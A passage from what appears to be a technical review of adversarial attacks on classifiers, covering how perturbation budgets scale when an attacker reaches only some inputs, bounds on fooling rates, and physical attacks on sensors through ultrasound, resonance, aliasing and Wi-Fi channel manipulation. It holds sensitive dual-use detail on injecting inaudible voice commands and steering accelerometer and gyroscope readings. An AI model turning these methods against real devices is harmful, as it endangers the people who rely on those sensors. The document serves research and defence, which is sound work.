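The averaging makes the rule approximate. For q > 1, the average of a root is at most the root of the average, so the formula tends to overstate what the attacker can do. The rule also treats every subspace as average, although some random subspaces include the heaviest weights and others miss them. Both errors are small if many inputs have similar weights and large if a few inputs dominate. If a single input carried all the weight, an attacker with a random tenth of the inputs would have full control over the score a tenth of the time and none otherwise. Under ℓ2, the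 rule would predict about a third of full control every time (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). The rule is also approximate for a neural network because the network is only roughly linear near each example and its weights differ from one example to another.

The rule fails for ℓ1 budgets. There 1/q is zero, so (d/n)^(1/q) is always 1 and dimension should make no difference. But an ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the available input with the largest weight, and the largest of 50 weights will usually be smaller than the largest of 500. The ratio between them depends on how the weights are distributed. Godfrey and colleagues assume a normal distribution and estimate the ratio as F⁻¹(1 − 1/d)/F⁻¹(1 − 1/n), where F is the distribution function of the absolute value of a standard normal variable. On handwritten digits, this correction worked reasonably well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected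 for larger ones. On their other datasets, success sometimes fell as the ℓ1 budget grew. Since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, the ℓ1 attacks were probably not finding the best perturbations.

### Experiments with random subspaces

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on three image classifiers: a small network for MNIST handwritten digits (784 inputs), a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs) and a ResNet50 for ImageNet (150,528 inputs). For each combination of budget and dimension, they drew a new random subspace for every image, ran 16 steps of PGD, and recorded the share of images the classifier then mislabeled. They tried 32 budgets and 32 dimensions on the two smaller datasets, and eight of each on ImageNet, using 10,000 ImageNet images.

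Attack success plotted against ε gave a separate curve for each subspace dimension d, and the smaller subspaces needed much larger budgets. The curves nearly coincided on all three datasets when success was plotted against ε·d/n for ℓ∞, or ε√(d/n) for ℓ2. Most of these subspaces consisted of randomly chosen pixel values. Randomly rotated subspaces gave similar results on MNIST under ℓ2.

The rule converts one success rate into another, so a tester first has to measure how success grows with the budget for one attacker, such as one with access to every input, and can then estimate it for others. Under the rule, the point where success drops sharply depends on the budget, so it need not be at a tenth of the input dimensions, where Godfrey and colleagues saw it. If an attacker with every input has far more budget than needed, losing nine tenths of the inputs reduces success only slightly, but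 if the budget is barely sufficient, even a small loss of inputs reduces it noticeably.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved an older, ℓ2 version of the rule in *Robustness of classifiers*. They showed that when an attacker is confined to a random d-dimensional subspace, the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a linear classifier with n inputs is, with high probability, close to √(n/d) times the smallest unrestricted perturbation. The range around √(n/d) narrows as d grows. For a two-label classifier with 500 inputs and a random 50-dimensional subspace, their formula puts the factor between about 2.5 and 4.4 in at least 90 per cent of cases.

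Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved decision boundaries, provided they are flat enough. An attacker restricted to a small random subspace needs a larger perturbation to reach the boundary, so the boundary must stay nearly flat over a longer distance. They measured flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most curved point. For a 50-dimensional subspace of a 500-dimensional space, their condition requires this radius to be roughly 95 times the distance to the boundary for an unrestricted attacker. They could not check this directly in thousands of dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of trained networks. The boundaries looked almost flat except where the regions of several labels met.

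They also measured the factor on four trained image networks, using 1,000 images for each. When the subspace has a hundredth of the input dimensions, theory predicts that the smallest perturbation will be 10 times as large as without the restriction. The measured averages ranged from 10.4 to 11. Results varied most on MNIST, where the subspace had only about eight dimensions and the standard deviation was a third of the predicted value. Many sensor classifiers have a few hundred inputs or fewer, so an attacker who controls a small fraction of them may do much better or worse than the average.

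### How much safer is a model if the attacker reaches 50 of 500 inputs?

The scaling rule gives an answer to the question Godfrey and colleagues ask about a model with 500 inputs. To match an attacker who can change every input, an attacker who can change only a random 50 needs about 3.2 (√10) times the ℓ2 budget, or 10 times the ℓ∞ budget. The table also gives the factors for subspaces of 100 and 5 dimensions. The ℓ1 column uses the estimate based on normally distributed weights and is the least reliable.

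| Dimensions available, out of 500 | ℓ2 budget needed | ℓ∞ budget needed | ℓ1 budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 times | 5 times | 1.2 times |
| 50 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 10 times | 100 times | 2.4 times |

A tester can also use the rule in the other direction, to estimate success rates from one set of ordinary attacks on the whole input. The 50-input attacker should succeed about as often at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 as the 500-input attacker does at 0.02.

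How much a larger budget hinders an attacker depends on their equipment and on what the system can detect, so these factors do not mean that the model is 3.2 or 10 times safer. Someone who completely controls the data from one sensor may easily make changes 10 times as large, but the sensor's range can still stop them. If the 500-input attacker needs to change readings by 15 per cent of the range, the 50-input attacker would need to change them by 150 per cent, which is impossible with valid readings.

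### Why dimension is not a risk score

An attacker who has captured a sensor controls a particular subspace rather than a random one. For a linear classifier under ℓ2, the budget this attacker needs depends on the captured inputs' share of the total squared weight, so it can vary even when the dimension is fixed. For example, if an attacker controls 50 of 500 inputs and they carry a tenth of the squared weight, the attacker needs 3.2 times the budget of someone who controls every input, as the rule for random subspaces predicts. If the same 50 inputs carry 90 per cent, the attacker needs only 1.05 times the budget, and if they carry a thousandth, about 32 times.

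Some carefully structured subspaces behave roughly like random ones. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random positions and sizes, with about one dimension for every 228 input dimensions. They found an imperceptible perturbation in this subspace that made a network label a photograph "pineapple". They demonstrated this on only one image, and a subspace made of randomly placed words is still fairly random. There is no similar reason to expect a single sensor's channels to behave like a random subspace.

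A tester can learn more from how well the subspace lines up with the classifier's gradients than from its dimension. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) built a theory on this idea in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. They scale the gradient of the classifier's score at each input to length 1 and project it onto the subspace. The length of the projection, here called the alignment, lies between 0 and 1. An alignment of 1 means that the attacker can move in the most effective direction, while an alignment of 0 means that a small movement within the subspace leaves the score almost unchanged.

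A subspace is adversarially viable, with parameters α and r, if the alignment is at least α for all but a fraction r of the inputs. For a random d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional input space, the alignment is usually close to √(d/n), which again gives the ℓ2 scaling rule. With d = 50 and n = 500, the alignment is about 0.32. The definition also applies to non-random subspaces, such as those spanned by a particular sensor's channels or by directions an attacker has chosen carefully.

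### Bounds on the fooling rate

Dohmatob and colleagues consider classifiers with two labels. They define the fooling rate of a subspace as the share of inputs with one predicted label that can be moved to the other label by a perturbation in the subspace with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. This is the rate for the best possible attacker, so it does not depend on any search algorithm. They estimate each input's margin, m(x), as the score divided by the length of its gradient. For a linear classifier, this estimate is the exact distance to the boundary.

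Their lower bound requires the score to be nearly linear around each input. Suppose that the gradient has length at least β for all but a share γ of the inputs, and that it changes by at most θ within a distance R of any input. Then, for a viable subspace and any budget up to R, the average fooling rate is at least

P(m(x) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε) − r − γ,

where P is the share of inputs that satisfy the condition in brackets. An attacker with alignment α makes progress like an unrestricted attacker with budget αε. The term θ/β allows for the gradient turning along the way, and the last two terms remove the inputs for which the alignment or the gradient is too small. If α is no larger than θ/β, the bound does not apply. A second version, for scores whose gradients change smoothly, replaces α − θ/β with α/2 and holds only up to a budget that depends on how fast the gradient can change.

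An attacker may need only a low-dimensional subspace. For example, suppose a linear classifier has normally distributed inputs of dimension n and a boundary through the origin. Perturbations of length up to n^(1/4) within a random subspace of √n dimensions are enough to fool it on about 68 per cent of inputs. If the inputs have 10,000 dimensions, the subspace has 100 and the perturbation has a maximum length of 10, while a typical input has length 100.

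They also prove that if the score is a convex function and the alignment never exceeds α̃ anywhere on the side being attacked, the fooling rate is at most P(m(x) ≤ α̃ε). For a linear classifier, this upper bound equals the lower bound. But the score of a trained network is not generally convex, and the gradient may turn towards the subspace as the attacker moves the input, so a low alignment measured on test inputs cannot guarantee a low fooling rate. For ordinary networks, the theory can at best show that a subspace is dangerous.

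### A worked case: directions that hold 80 per cent of the gradient variance

Dohmatob and colleagues also prove a viability guarantee for the directions that a classifier's gradients share most strongly. For example, if the top few directions hold 80 per cent of the gradient variance, meaning that the squared alignment with them averages 0.8 over all inputs, the guarantee gives a minimum share of inputs with an alignment of at least 0.5.

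Call that share s. These inputs have a squared alignment of at most 1, because the gradients have length 1. The rest have a squared alignment below 0.25. The average can reach 0.8 only if

s · 1 + (1 − s) · 0.25 ≥ 0.8,

which gives s ≥ 0.55/0.75, or about 73 per cent. At least 73 per cent of inputs therefore have half or more of their unit gradient inside the subspace, measured by length. If the score is close to linear near those inputs, restricting the attacker to this subspace at most doubles the ℓ2 budget needed.

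The calculation does not use the number of directions in the subspace, whether 5 or 50. But a random subspace would need about a quarter of the input dimensions, such as 125 out of 500, to reach a typical alignment of 0.5.

The tester also needs the margins to get a fooling rate. If 90 per cent of inputs have an estimated margin of at most 0.5, and the gradient hardly changes over a distance of 1, an attack with a budget of 1 fools at least 90 − 27 = 63 per cent of inputs.

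In the proof, "variance" means the average squared projection of the gradients, calculated without subtracting their mean. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean, which can remove the direction most useful to an attacker. In the extreme case of a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so subtracting the mean leaves nothing. A tester who gets a variance figure of 80 per cent from a standard analysis therefore cannot apply the 73 per cent guarantee directly.

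### Tests of the bounds

Dohmatob and colleagues compared their lower bounds on the fooling rate with the results of PGD attacks in random subspaces. They attacked two-layer networks with 784 simulated inputs, some untrained and some with only the last layer trained, and a fully trained network that distinguished the digits 0 and 8. The measured fooling rates were always above the lower bounds. Results were similar for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a network trained to resist attacks, whose fooling rates were slightly lower.

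In another experiment, they calculated gradients for 1,000 inputs and used the strongest shared direction as a universal perturbation on separate test data. That direction accounted for far more of the gradients than any other, and the fooling rate along it rose rapidly with the perturbation budget.

The proofs do not cover fully trained networks, except two-layer ones whose parameters stay close to their starting values during training. For the plotted bounds, Dohmatob and colleagues set θ to zero and R to infinity, which treats each network as linear. The experiments therefore show only that a linear approximation gave conservative predictions for the networks they tried. These predictions were sometimes well below the measured rates, so they are of limited use for estimating exactly how dangerous a random subspace is.

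A single well-chosen direction can also be effective against neural networks that process signals. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) calculates a perturbation direction for each of a set of radio signals and uses the first principal component of these directions as a universal perturbation. This method took much less computation than the earlier algorithm for universal perturbations and fooled the classifier more often on the paper's dataset. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies a similar method to neural networks that recover transmitted messages from noisy signals. It smooths the gradients with random noise, then derives the direction from their averaged products.

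### Geometry or linearity?

The success of the scaling rule bears on a wider dispute about why small adversarial perturbations exist. One explanation is that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the points of a region lie close to its edge, so a small perturbation moves them outside it. The other explanation is local linearity. A score that adds up thousands of small contributions can change a great deal when an attacker shifts every input slightly in the right direction.

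*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022), a preprint of the 2023 paper, considers a label whose decision region is an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 filled evenly with inputs. It shows that a push of length ε in any fixed direction, chosen without looking at the classifier, moves at least 1 − e^(−ε²n/8) of the inputs out of the ball. In 500 dimensions, a push of length 0.3 moves more than 99 per cent of them out.

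Photographs are evidently not spread evenly through large, ball-shaped decision regions. If they were, a random push in 150,000 dimensions of 4 per cent of the radius would move almost all of them out of their region. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added random vectors with about 4 per cent of the typical photograph's norm, only a tenth of the labels changed.

Some theorems state that adversarial examples become unavoidable as dimension grows, provided each class is spread out enough. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined this assumption of the geometric argument more directly. They enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the class's principal components and calculated its volume, which shrank at least exponentially with dimension. For a dataset of vegetable seeds, the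 average rate of shrinkage rose from 0.80 per dimension for 32 × 32 pixel images to 2.91 for 96 × 96. For classes this concentrated, the theorem they checked predicts a success probability below zero at realistic perturbation sizes, so it gives no information.

The volumes are rough estimates. To get enough data, the researchers expanded each class to at least 30,000 images by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. The seed classes had only 300 originals each. The copies resemble each other, so the boxes are probably too small. Concentrated classes don't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes might still lie close together.

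They then attacked 192 networks, trained on three datasets at four resolutions, with and without defences. They compared resolutions by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per input value, needed to make a network mislabel 90 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, the required MSE fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. Attacks that had to produce a particular label also became easier as resolution increased.

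The choice of measure affects how to read this result. MSE is ε²/n, where ε is the ℓ2 norm, so dividing by the number of inputs makes the same ℓ2 perturbation look smaller in a larger image. Converting the published figures gives a different trend:

| Dataset | MSE at 64 × 64 | MSE at 400 × 400 | ℓ2 norm at 64 × 64 | ℓ2 norm at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
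| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

The attacker needed a larger ℓ2 perturbation for the larger images, though it was smaller relative to the image. A tester with a fixed ℓ2 budget would have concluded that higher resolution made the networks more robust.

Higher dimension alone does not reduce the MSE an attack needs. An attack on a network that averaged a large image down to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it would need roughly the same MSE at either size. The MSE presumably fell because the networks trained on larger images had learned to use fine detail, which also gave the attacker more to exploit.

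The experiment with CLIP, one of the four architectures, comes close to testing how the reachable subspace affects an attack. CLIP is an image encoder that always receives 224 × 224 pixels, so the software resized every image before classification. An attacker on 64 × 64 images could therefore reach only a smooth 12,288-dimensional subspace of the encoder's 150,528-dimensional input. On the undefended food classifiers, the required MSE fell from about 4.0 millionths at 64 × 64 to 0.6 millionths at 400 × 400, although the encoder was unchanged. The researchers trained a new final classifier for each resolution, so the larger reachable subspace may not explain all of the difference.

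*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks that do not use the model's internals, also found that attacks succeed less often on lower-dimensional images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

Local linearity is better supported as an explanation of the scaling rule. The simplest linear model predicts the correct exponent for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Godfrey and colleagues compared this model with a formula taken from a geometric argument, which predicts that success does not depend on dimension under either norm. The formula fits their experiments poorly, but they do not reject the geometric argument, because it rests on a chain of inequalities and was not meant to predict exact rates.

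*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that linearity cannot be the full explanation. If networks were simply linear, a single gradient step would work as well as an iterative attack such as PGD, but it does not. The paper proposes instead that the set of inputs a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions.

Linearity also does not explain why a network is sensitive to some directions and not others. One proposed explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but stop predicting it under small perturbations. Another is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the arrangement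 of overlapping features determines which directions the network is sensitive to. In toy models, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition.

The two proposals may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used synthetic data in which the features that would survive perturbation were chosen in advance. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly the features that would not survive, which left fewer features to overlap. This means that the dangerous directions depend on what the classifier has learned, so anyone assessing a sensor has to measure them.

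### Evidence from sensors

Nobody appears to have tested the scaling rule on real sensor data. Godfrey et al., Fawzi et al., and Dohmatob et al. all used images or simulated inputs. The closest sensor experiments restrict the attacker but do not systematically vary dimension and budget.

*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) studied a detector that monitored 12 features of an industrial process. The researchers falsified sensor readings to try to hide 24 attacks that the detector had caught, and they succeeded with 23. With purely continuous data, they had to falsify 2.87 features on average, about a quarter of the total. Attacks that had raised alarms on six or more features required 5.63 falsified features on average, compared with 1.4 for the others. In one case, falsifying a single sensor's readings hid an attack that four sensors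 had revealed. The researchers chose which features to falsify, so these figures apply to a selective attacker and cannot confirm a rule about random subsets.

An attacker can also be restricted to part of a time series. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) used recordings from monitors that measure beam losses in a particle accelerator. The researchers perturbed one short stretch of a recording within an ℓ∞ budget. This changed the label throughout that stretch and left the rest of the recording essentially as it was. They tried this on one recording and did not compare stretches of different lengths.

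Existing data and standard attacks would be enough to test the scaling rule directly. If the smartphone activity classifier took raw windows, it would have 768 inputs, half of them from the gyroscope. The rule predicts that an attacker who controls a random half of the inputs would need 1.4 times the ℓ2 budget, or twice the ℓ∞ budget, of an attacker who controls all of them. Running the same attack on the gyroscope alone, and then on the accelerometer alone, would show how far real sensors depart from that prediction.

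## How a physical signal changes what the classifier receives

The scaling rule and the bounds on the fooling rate assume an attacker who can add any perturbation in a subspace, up to a size limit. An attacker outside the device instead chooses a sound, a light beam or a radio wave, and the sensor's hardware determines which readings result.

### Signals outside the intended band

Engineers design a sensor to convert one physical quantity, within some range of strengths and frequencies, into numbers. Xiao and colleagues call this conversion the in-band mapping and write it y = f(x). Real components also respond to signals they were not designed to measure, and these responses are out-of-band mappings.

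An out-of-range signal is of the physical kind the sensor is meant to measure, but is too strong or at the wrong frequency. For example, a microphone built for audible sound also picks up ultrasound. A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind, such as sound that shakes an accelerometer. This foreign signal z adds an unwanted response g(z) to the sensor's output or distorts that output.

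Xiao and colleagues describe each attack as a chain of energy conversions that must end in an electrical signal. When a laser beam of varying brightness hits a microphone, the light becomes heat, the heat moves the microphone's diaphragm, and the movement becomes a voltage. If any conversion is inefficient, the attack is harmless. For example, radio waves rarely disturb the mechanical parts of accelerometers and gyroscopes, probably because those parts are much smaller than ordinary radio wavelengths.

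The model excludes attacks that use the quantity the sensor is supposed to measure, such as laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* similarly does not count heating a thermometer with a flame as an out-of-band attack, because the temperature has actually changed. The classifier gets misleading numbers in either case, but the distinction affects what better hardware can do. A filter can remove ultrasound from a microphone's signal without harming speech, but no filter can remove a false Wi-Fi signal from the channel the receiver is using.

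### Saturation

A component saturates when its input reaches x_max. Beyond that point its output stays at a constant c, so f′(x) = c for x ≥ x_max. If a strong laser saturates part of a camera's detector, those pixels all output the maximum value, and the image loses the detail from that part of the scene.

Saturation can also turn an oscillation into a constant. Suppose a signal swings between −3 and 3, and an amplifier cuts off everything above 1 but passes the negative half unchanged. The signal's average falls from 0 to about −0.5. A low-pass filter after the amplifier then removes the oscillation and lets the average through, so the sensor outputs a steady value that has no physical cause. If the amplifier cut both halves equally, the average would stay at 0 and the distortion would appear only at higher frequencies.

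Trippel and colleagues found constant false readings of this kind in 13 of the 20 accelerometer models they tested with sound. By varying the loudness, they changed the false reading and made the sensor output a slow waveform of their choice for as long as the sound played. The filter worked correctly throughout. The hardware remedy is an amplifier with enough range to handle the strongest vibration without clipping, but a wider range tends to reduce sensitivity to faint movements, and the change does not help sensors already in use.

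### Nonlinearity and microphones

Below saturation, an amplifier or transducer should multiply its input by a fixed number. In practice its output also contains small higher powers of the input:

f′(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

For an oscillation x = v sin ωt, the squared term equals a₂v²/2 − (a₂v²/2) cos 2ωt. The first part is a constant that grows with the square of the signal's amplitude. The other even powers in the series also contribute to this constant. When two oscillations are present at once, the squared term also produces one at the difference between their frequencies. For example, inaudible ultrasound at 30,000 and 30,400 Hz leaves a 400 Hz tone in the microphone's electrical signal.

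An attacker can use the same effect to deliver speech. If the amplitude of an ultrasonic wave follows 1 + m(t), where m(t) is a recorded voice, squaring the wave and removing the high frequencies leaves a signal proportional to ½ + m + m²/2, which contains the voice m with some distortion from m². The speech recogniser then receives a command that nobody in the room heard. *DolphinAttack* (2017) confirmed the mechanism by measuring a 2 kHz signal at the output of two kinds of microphone exposed to modulated ultrasound. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), the attack succeeded every time on an Android phone 3 metres away and 80 per cent of the time on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away.

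Microphone designers can reduce the response to ultrasound and make amplifiers more linear, but Xiao and colleagues consider some nonlinearity unavoidable. Neither change would stop a laser attack, because the laser moves the diaphragm by heating and its brightness can directly follow the voice signal. *GhostTalk* (2022), which reviews both methods, reports that background noise makes ultrasonic attacks less successful, while the laser attack withstands noise and works at long range but needs a clear line of sight. An opaque shield blocks the light, but it must still let sound reach the microphone.

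### Resonance

An accelerometer's sensing mass sits on springs and vibrates most strongly at its natural frequency. Sound at that frequency can push the mass back and forth even when the device is still. Xiao and colleagues write the response as g(z) = A cos(ωt + φ), where ω is the angular frequency of the sound, A is the strength of the response and φ is its phase, the point in the cycle at which it starts. When Trippel and colleagues shook an accelerometer at 70 Hz while playing a much higher tone, the output was the sum of the signals from the shaking and the sound. *Siren Song* (2025) uses the same additive model for the motion sensors in virtual-reality headsets.

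Two copies of each accelerometer model behaved identically in Trippel's tests, which supports the assumption that an attacker can prepare an attack using another copy of the same model. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the affected ones.

Damping material around the sensor weakens the vibration before the sensor converts it into an electrical signal. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports earlier tests in which 12 mm of metallic cloth easily cut the false signal in gyroscopes by 65 per cent, and by up to 90 per cent. If the response is proportional to the sound pressure, an attacker could offset a 90 per cent reduction by increasing the pressure tenfold. The cloth is also much thicker than the sensor, and enclosing a sensor can trap heat and add cost.

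### Aliasing

Resonance produces a vibration at thousands of cycles a second, which looks nothing like human movement. Sampling can turn it into something that does. When a digitiser takes f_s readings a second, a tone of frequency f above half that rate appears at

f_alias = |f − k·f_s|,

where k is the whole number nearest to f/f_s.

An accelerometer that takes 1,000 readings a second records a 2,995 Hz tone as a 5 Hz signal, because the tone is 5 Hz away from 3,000 Hz, the nearest multiple of the sampling rate. The tone completes 2.995 cycles between readings, but each reading shows only where the tone is in its cycle, so it appears to slip back by 0.005 of a cycle each time. These slips add up to one full cycle every 200 readings, or five cycles a second. A 3,000 Hz tone would be at the same point in its cycle at every reading and would appear as a constant acceleration.

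An ideal analogue filter in front of the digitiser would remove everything above 500 Hz, including this tone. Real filters weaken high frequencies gradually, and 15 of the 20 accelerometer models Trippel tested let through enough of the vibration to produce fluctuating false readings. Tu and colleagues found that many inertial sensors are vulnerable even though they have an analogue filter, perhaps because its cut-off is too high. A digital filter cannot remove the false 5 Hz signal, because once digitised it is identical to a real one.

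Stronger filtering also has drawbacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *ADC-Bank* that a very sharp filter keeps oscillating after a sudden change, and that analogue filters delay some frequencies more than others. Sampling fast enough to record the vibration faithfully would avoid aliasing, but it would make the digitiser more expensive and lower its resolution.

Trippel and colleagues proposed randomised sampling, which adds a small random delay to each reading. A 3,000 Hz tone completes a cycle in a third of a millisecond, so random delays of up to that length sample it at unpredictable points and turn the false signal into noise. A real 5 Hz movement hardly changes in that time. But the noise remains in the data, and Tu and colleagues warn that small timing errors may accumulate in systems that add up readings over long periods. Trippel and colleagues also proposed averaging two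 readings taken half a cycle of the attacking tone apart, so that the tone's contributions cancel. This requires knowing the sensor's natural frequency. Neither method removes a constant offset created by clipping, because the offset is the same in every reading.

*ADC-Bank* detects aliasing by using several digitisers to sample one sensor at different rates. The 2,995 Hz tone appears at 5 Hz when sampled 1,000 times a second but at 195 Hz when sampled 700 times a second. A real 5 Hz movement appears at 5 Hz at both rates. Zhang and colleagues detected the injected sound on every sensor model they tested. A constant signal produced by clipping would again go undetected, because its frequency is zero at every sampling rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that clipping requires sound too loud for the attack to be practical from a distance.

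### From physical controls to classifier inputs

These mechanisms determine the attacker's reachable set. An attacker controls a few physical properties of the signal: its strength, frequency, timing, and direction. The sensor maps each setting of these controls, together with the true signal and noise, to one list of readings in the reachable set.

For an accelerometer exposed to a steady tone that aliases to a frequency f_alias, reading number i becomes

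x′ᵢ = xᵢ + A sin(2π·f_alias·i/f_s + φ).

The attacker sets A through the sound's loudness, f_alias through its pitch and φ through its timing. The sound's direction affects how strongly it reaches each axis, and some axes may not respond at all. In tests by Tu and colleagues, one camera stabiliser responded mainly on one axis, and another stabiliser responded only on a different axis.

With the frequency fixed, the possible perturbations form a two-dimensional subspace. If the attacker can also vary the frequency, the set becomes curved. The attacker can then produce a 2 Hz wave or a 5 Hz wave, but not their sum, because no single steady tone matches it. Three numbers describe every perturbation in the set, but for a window of 128 readings, the smallest subspace that contains them all has 128 dimensions. The scaling rule assumes that the attacker can combine directions freely, so neither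 3 nor 128 is a sensible dimension to use in it.

Nonlinearity curves the set of reachable points further. If part of a signal passes through unchanged and part passes through the squared term, the perturbation is Au + A²w, where A is the signal's strength and u and w are fixed lists of changes. Changing A then changes the perturbation's direction as well as its size, and the reachable points trace a parabola.

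An attacker who varies the signal over time has more control over the false readings. Tu and colleagues write the false reading as V[i] = A[i] · sin(Φ[i]), where A[i] is the signal's strength at reading i and Φ[i] is its phase. Because the sound goes through many cycles between readings, the attacker can in principle set each A[i] separately. They can make the positive half of a slow wave large and the negative half small, so that a gyroscope reports more turning one way than the other. They can also switch between two pitches on either side of a multiple of the sampling rate, which reverses the direction in which the false signal is changing and lets them keep it from becoming negative.

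An attack can delete the true signal by saturating the sensor, or remove measurements altogether by blocking Wi-Fi packets. The equivalent added perturbation then depends on the input, as it does in radio attacks that multiply the signal, so a perturbation prepared for one recording would not have the same effect on another.

The changes can also be large. Trippel and colleagues used sound to make motionless accelerometers report swings of 10 g from trough to peak, ten times the acceleration due to gravity. They also made a Fitbit count about 3,000 false steps an hour. Over a 128-reading window, a wave with a 10 g swing has an ℓ∞ norm of 5 g and an ℓ2 norm of about 40 g. The loudness of the sound and the range of the sensor limit this attacker.

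A tester can still use a computer to search for the worst case by optimising over the attacker's controls instead of the sensor readings. Xiao and colleagues describe studies that do this with gradient descent, or with trial-and-error methods when gradients are unavailable. The search needs an accurate model of the sensor, because errors in the model can make it include readings the attacker could not produce or miss ones they could.

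### Noise and poor timing

The formula for x′ᵢ gives the reading if the attacker sets the controls exactly, but an attacker outside the device does not know when the digitiser takes its readings. Trippel and colleagues show that a tone at an exact multiple of the sampling rate produces a false acceleration of A cos φ, where φ is measured relative to those unknown times. If the attacker aims for φ = 0, an error of 60 degrees halves the intended effect, 90 degrees removes it and 180 degrees reverses it. For a 3,000 Hz tone, 90 degrees is about 83 microseconds.

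The digitiser's clock also drifts. If it speeds up from 1,000 to 1,001 readings a second, the 2,995 Hz tone appears at 8 Hz instead of 5 Hz. Tu and colleagues prove that aliasing multiplies any drift in the sampling rate by k. Here k is 3, but it can be 100 or more for gyroscopes because they resonate at higher frequencies. At 200 readings a second, a drift of 0.01 Hz moves the false signal from a 20,000 Hz tone by 1 Hz.

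These errors limit how long an attacker can keep control. Trippel and colleagues held an aliased waveform for only one or two seconds on accelerometers with imprecise built-in digitisers, but for tens of seconds on sensors connected to precise ones, so better timing hardware made the attack easier. *Banshee* (2026), a study of drone cameras held steady by motors, reports that the direction of the camera's movement is uncertain for the same reason, since it depends on when the sound arrives relative to the sampling.

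An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by observing how the device responds and adjusting the signal. Tu and colleagues tested 25 devices containing inertial sensors, including phones, scooters and virtual-reality equipment. Sound affected 23 of them, and the researchers could steer the output of 17, usually by watching how the device moved and adjusting the sound by hand. In one demonstration, a phone app read the gyroscope directly and adjusted the sound automatically, which turned the heading in a navigation app by 6.85 radians, slightly more than a full circle, in 32 seconds. With fixed pitches, the automatic method worked for only a minute or two before the clock drifted too far.

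A tester who chooses the best φ for every input therefore measures the success rate of an attacker with perfect timing. For an attacker who cannot observe the sensor, it is fairer to average the success rate over random values of φ and realistic drift. Both rates are useful, but they can differ greatly when the attack needs to produce a particular false movement rather than just any disturbance.

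### Wi-Fi activity recognition

*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how radio sensing infers movement from changes in a signal's strength, delay, frequency and phase. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks by whether they alter the signal's source, the path it travels or the object that reflects it. All of these attacks can use ordinary radio frequencies, so the hardware measures the false signal as it would a real one.

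In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026), Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues alter the signal at its source. The household's own router acts as the attacker, to stop a connected device from secretly recognising what people are doing. The router alters the known symbols that the receiver uses to measure the channel, so the change appears in the measurement as if the room had caused it.

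If the router adds b to a symbol x, a receiver that should measure h on its antennas instead measures h(1 + b/x), so the router multiplies the measurements on all the receiving antennas by the same factor. Suppose three antennas should measure 2, 1 and 2, and the best perturbation for fooling the classifier would change them by 1, −1 and 1. The router cannot raise two measurements and lower the third. The closest change it can make is 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67, which is the projection of the desired change onto the direction (2, 1, 2). For each frequency, moment and transmitting antenna, the changes the router can make form a one-dimensional set, whose direction depends on where people and furniture are.

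This restriction weakened the attack only slightly. Kim and colleagues compared their method with a hypothetical attacker who could alter each antenna's measurement separately. To halve accuracy, the restricted attacker needed less than 1.9 decibels more perturbation, or about 1.24 times the amplitude. Under the ℓ2 scaling rule, an attacker limited to a random third of the dimensions would need about 1.7 times the amplitude. The comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues measured the perturbation at the transmitter, but the perturbation's direction again seems to have mattered more than the number of dimensions available.

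The router also has to act before a movement ends and without access to the classifier. Kim and colleagues trained a substitute classifier and used its gradients to compute perturbations for complete recordings. They then trained a second network to produce similar perturbations from only the five most recent channel measurements. They evaluated the method on seven activity classifiers, with data from five environments. Most tests applied the perturbations to recorded data, but they also ran a real-time trial with programmable radios.

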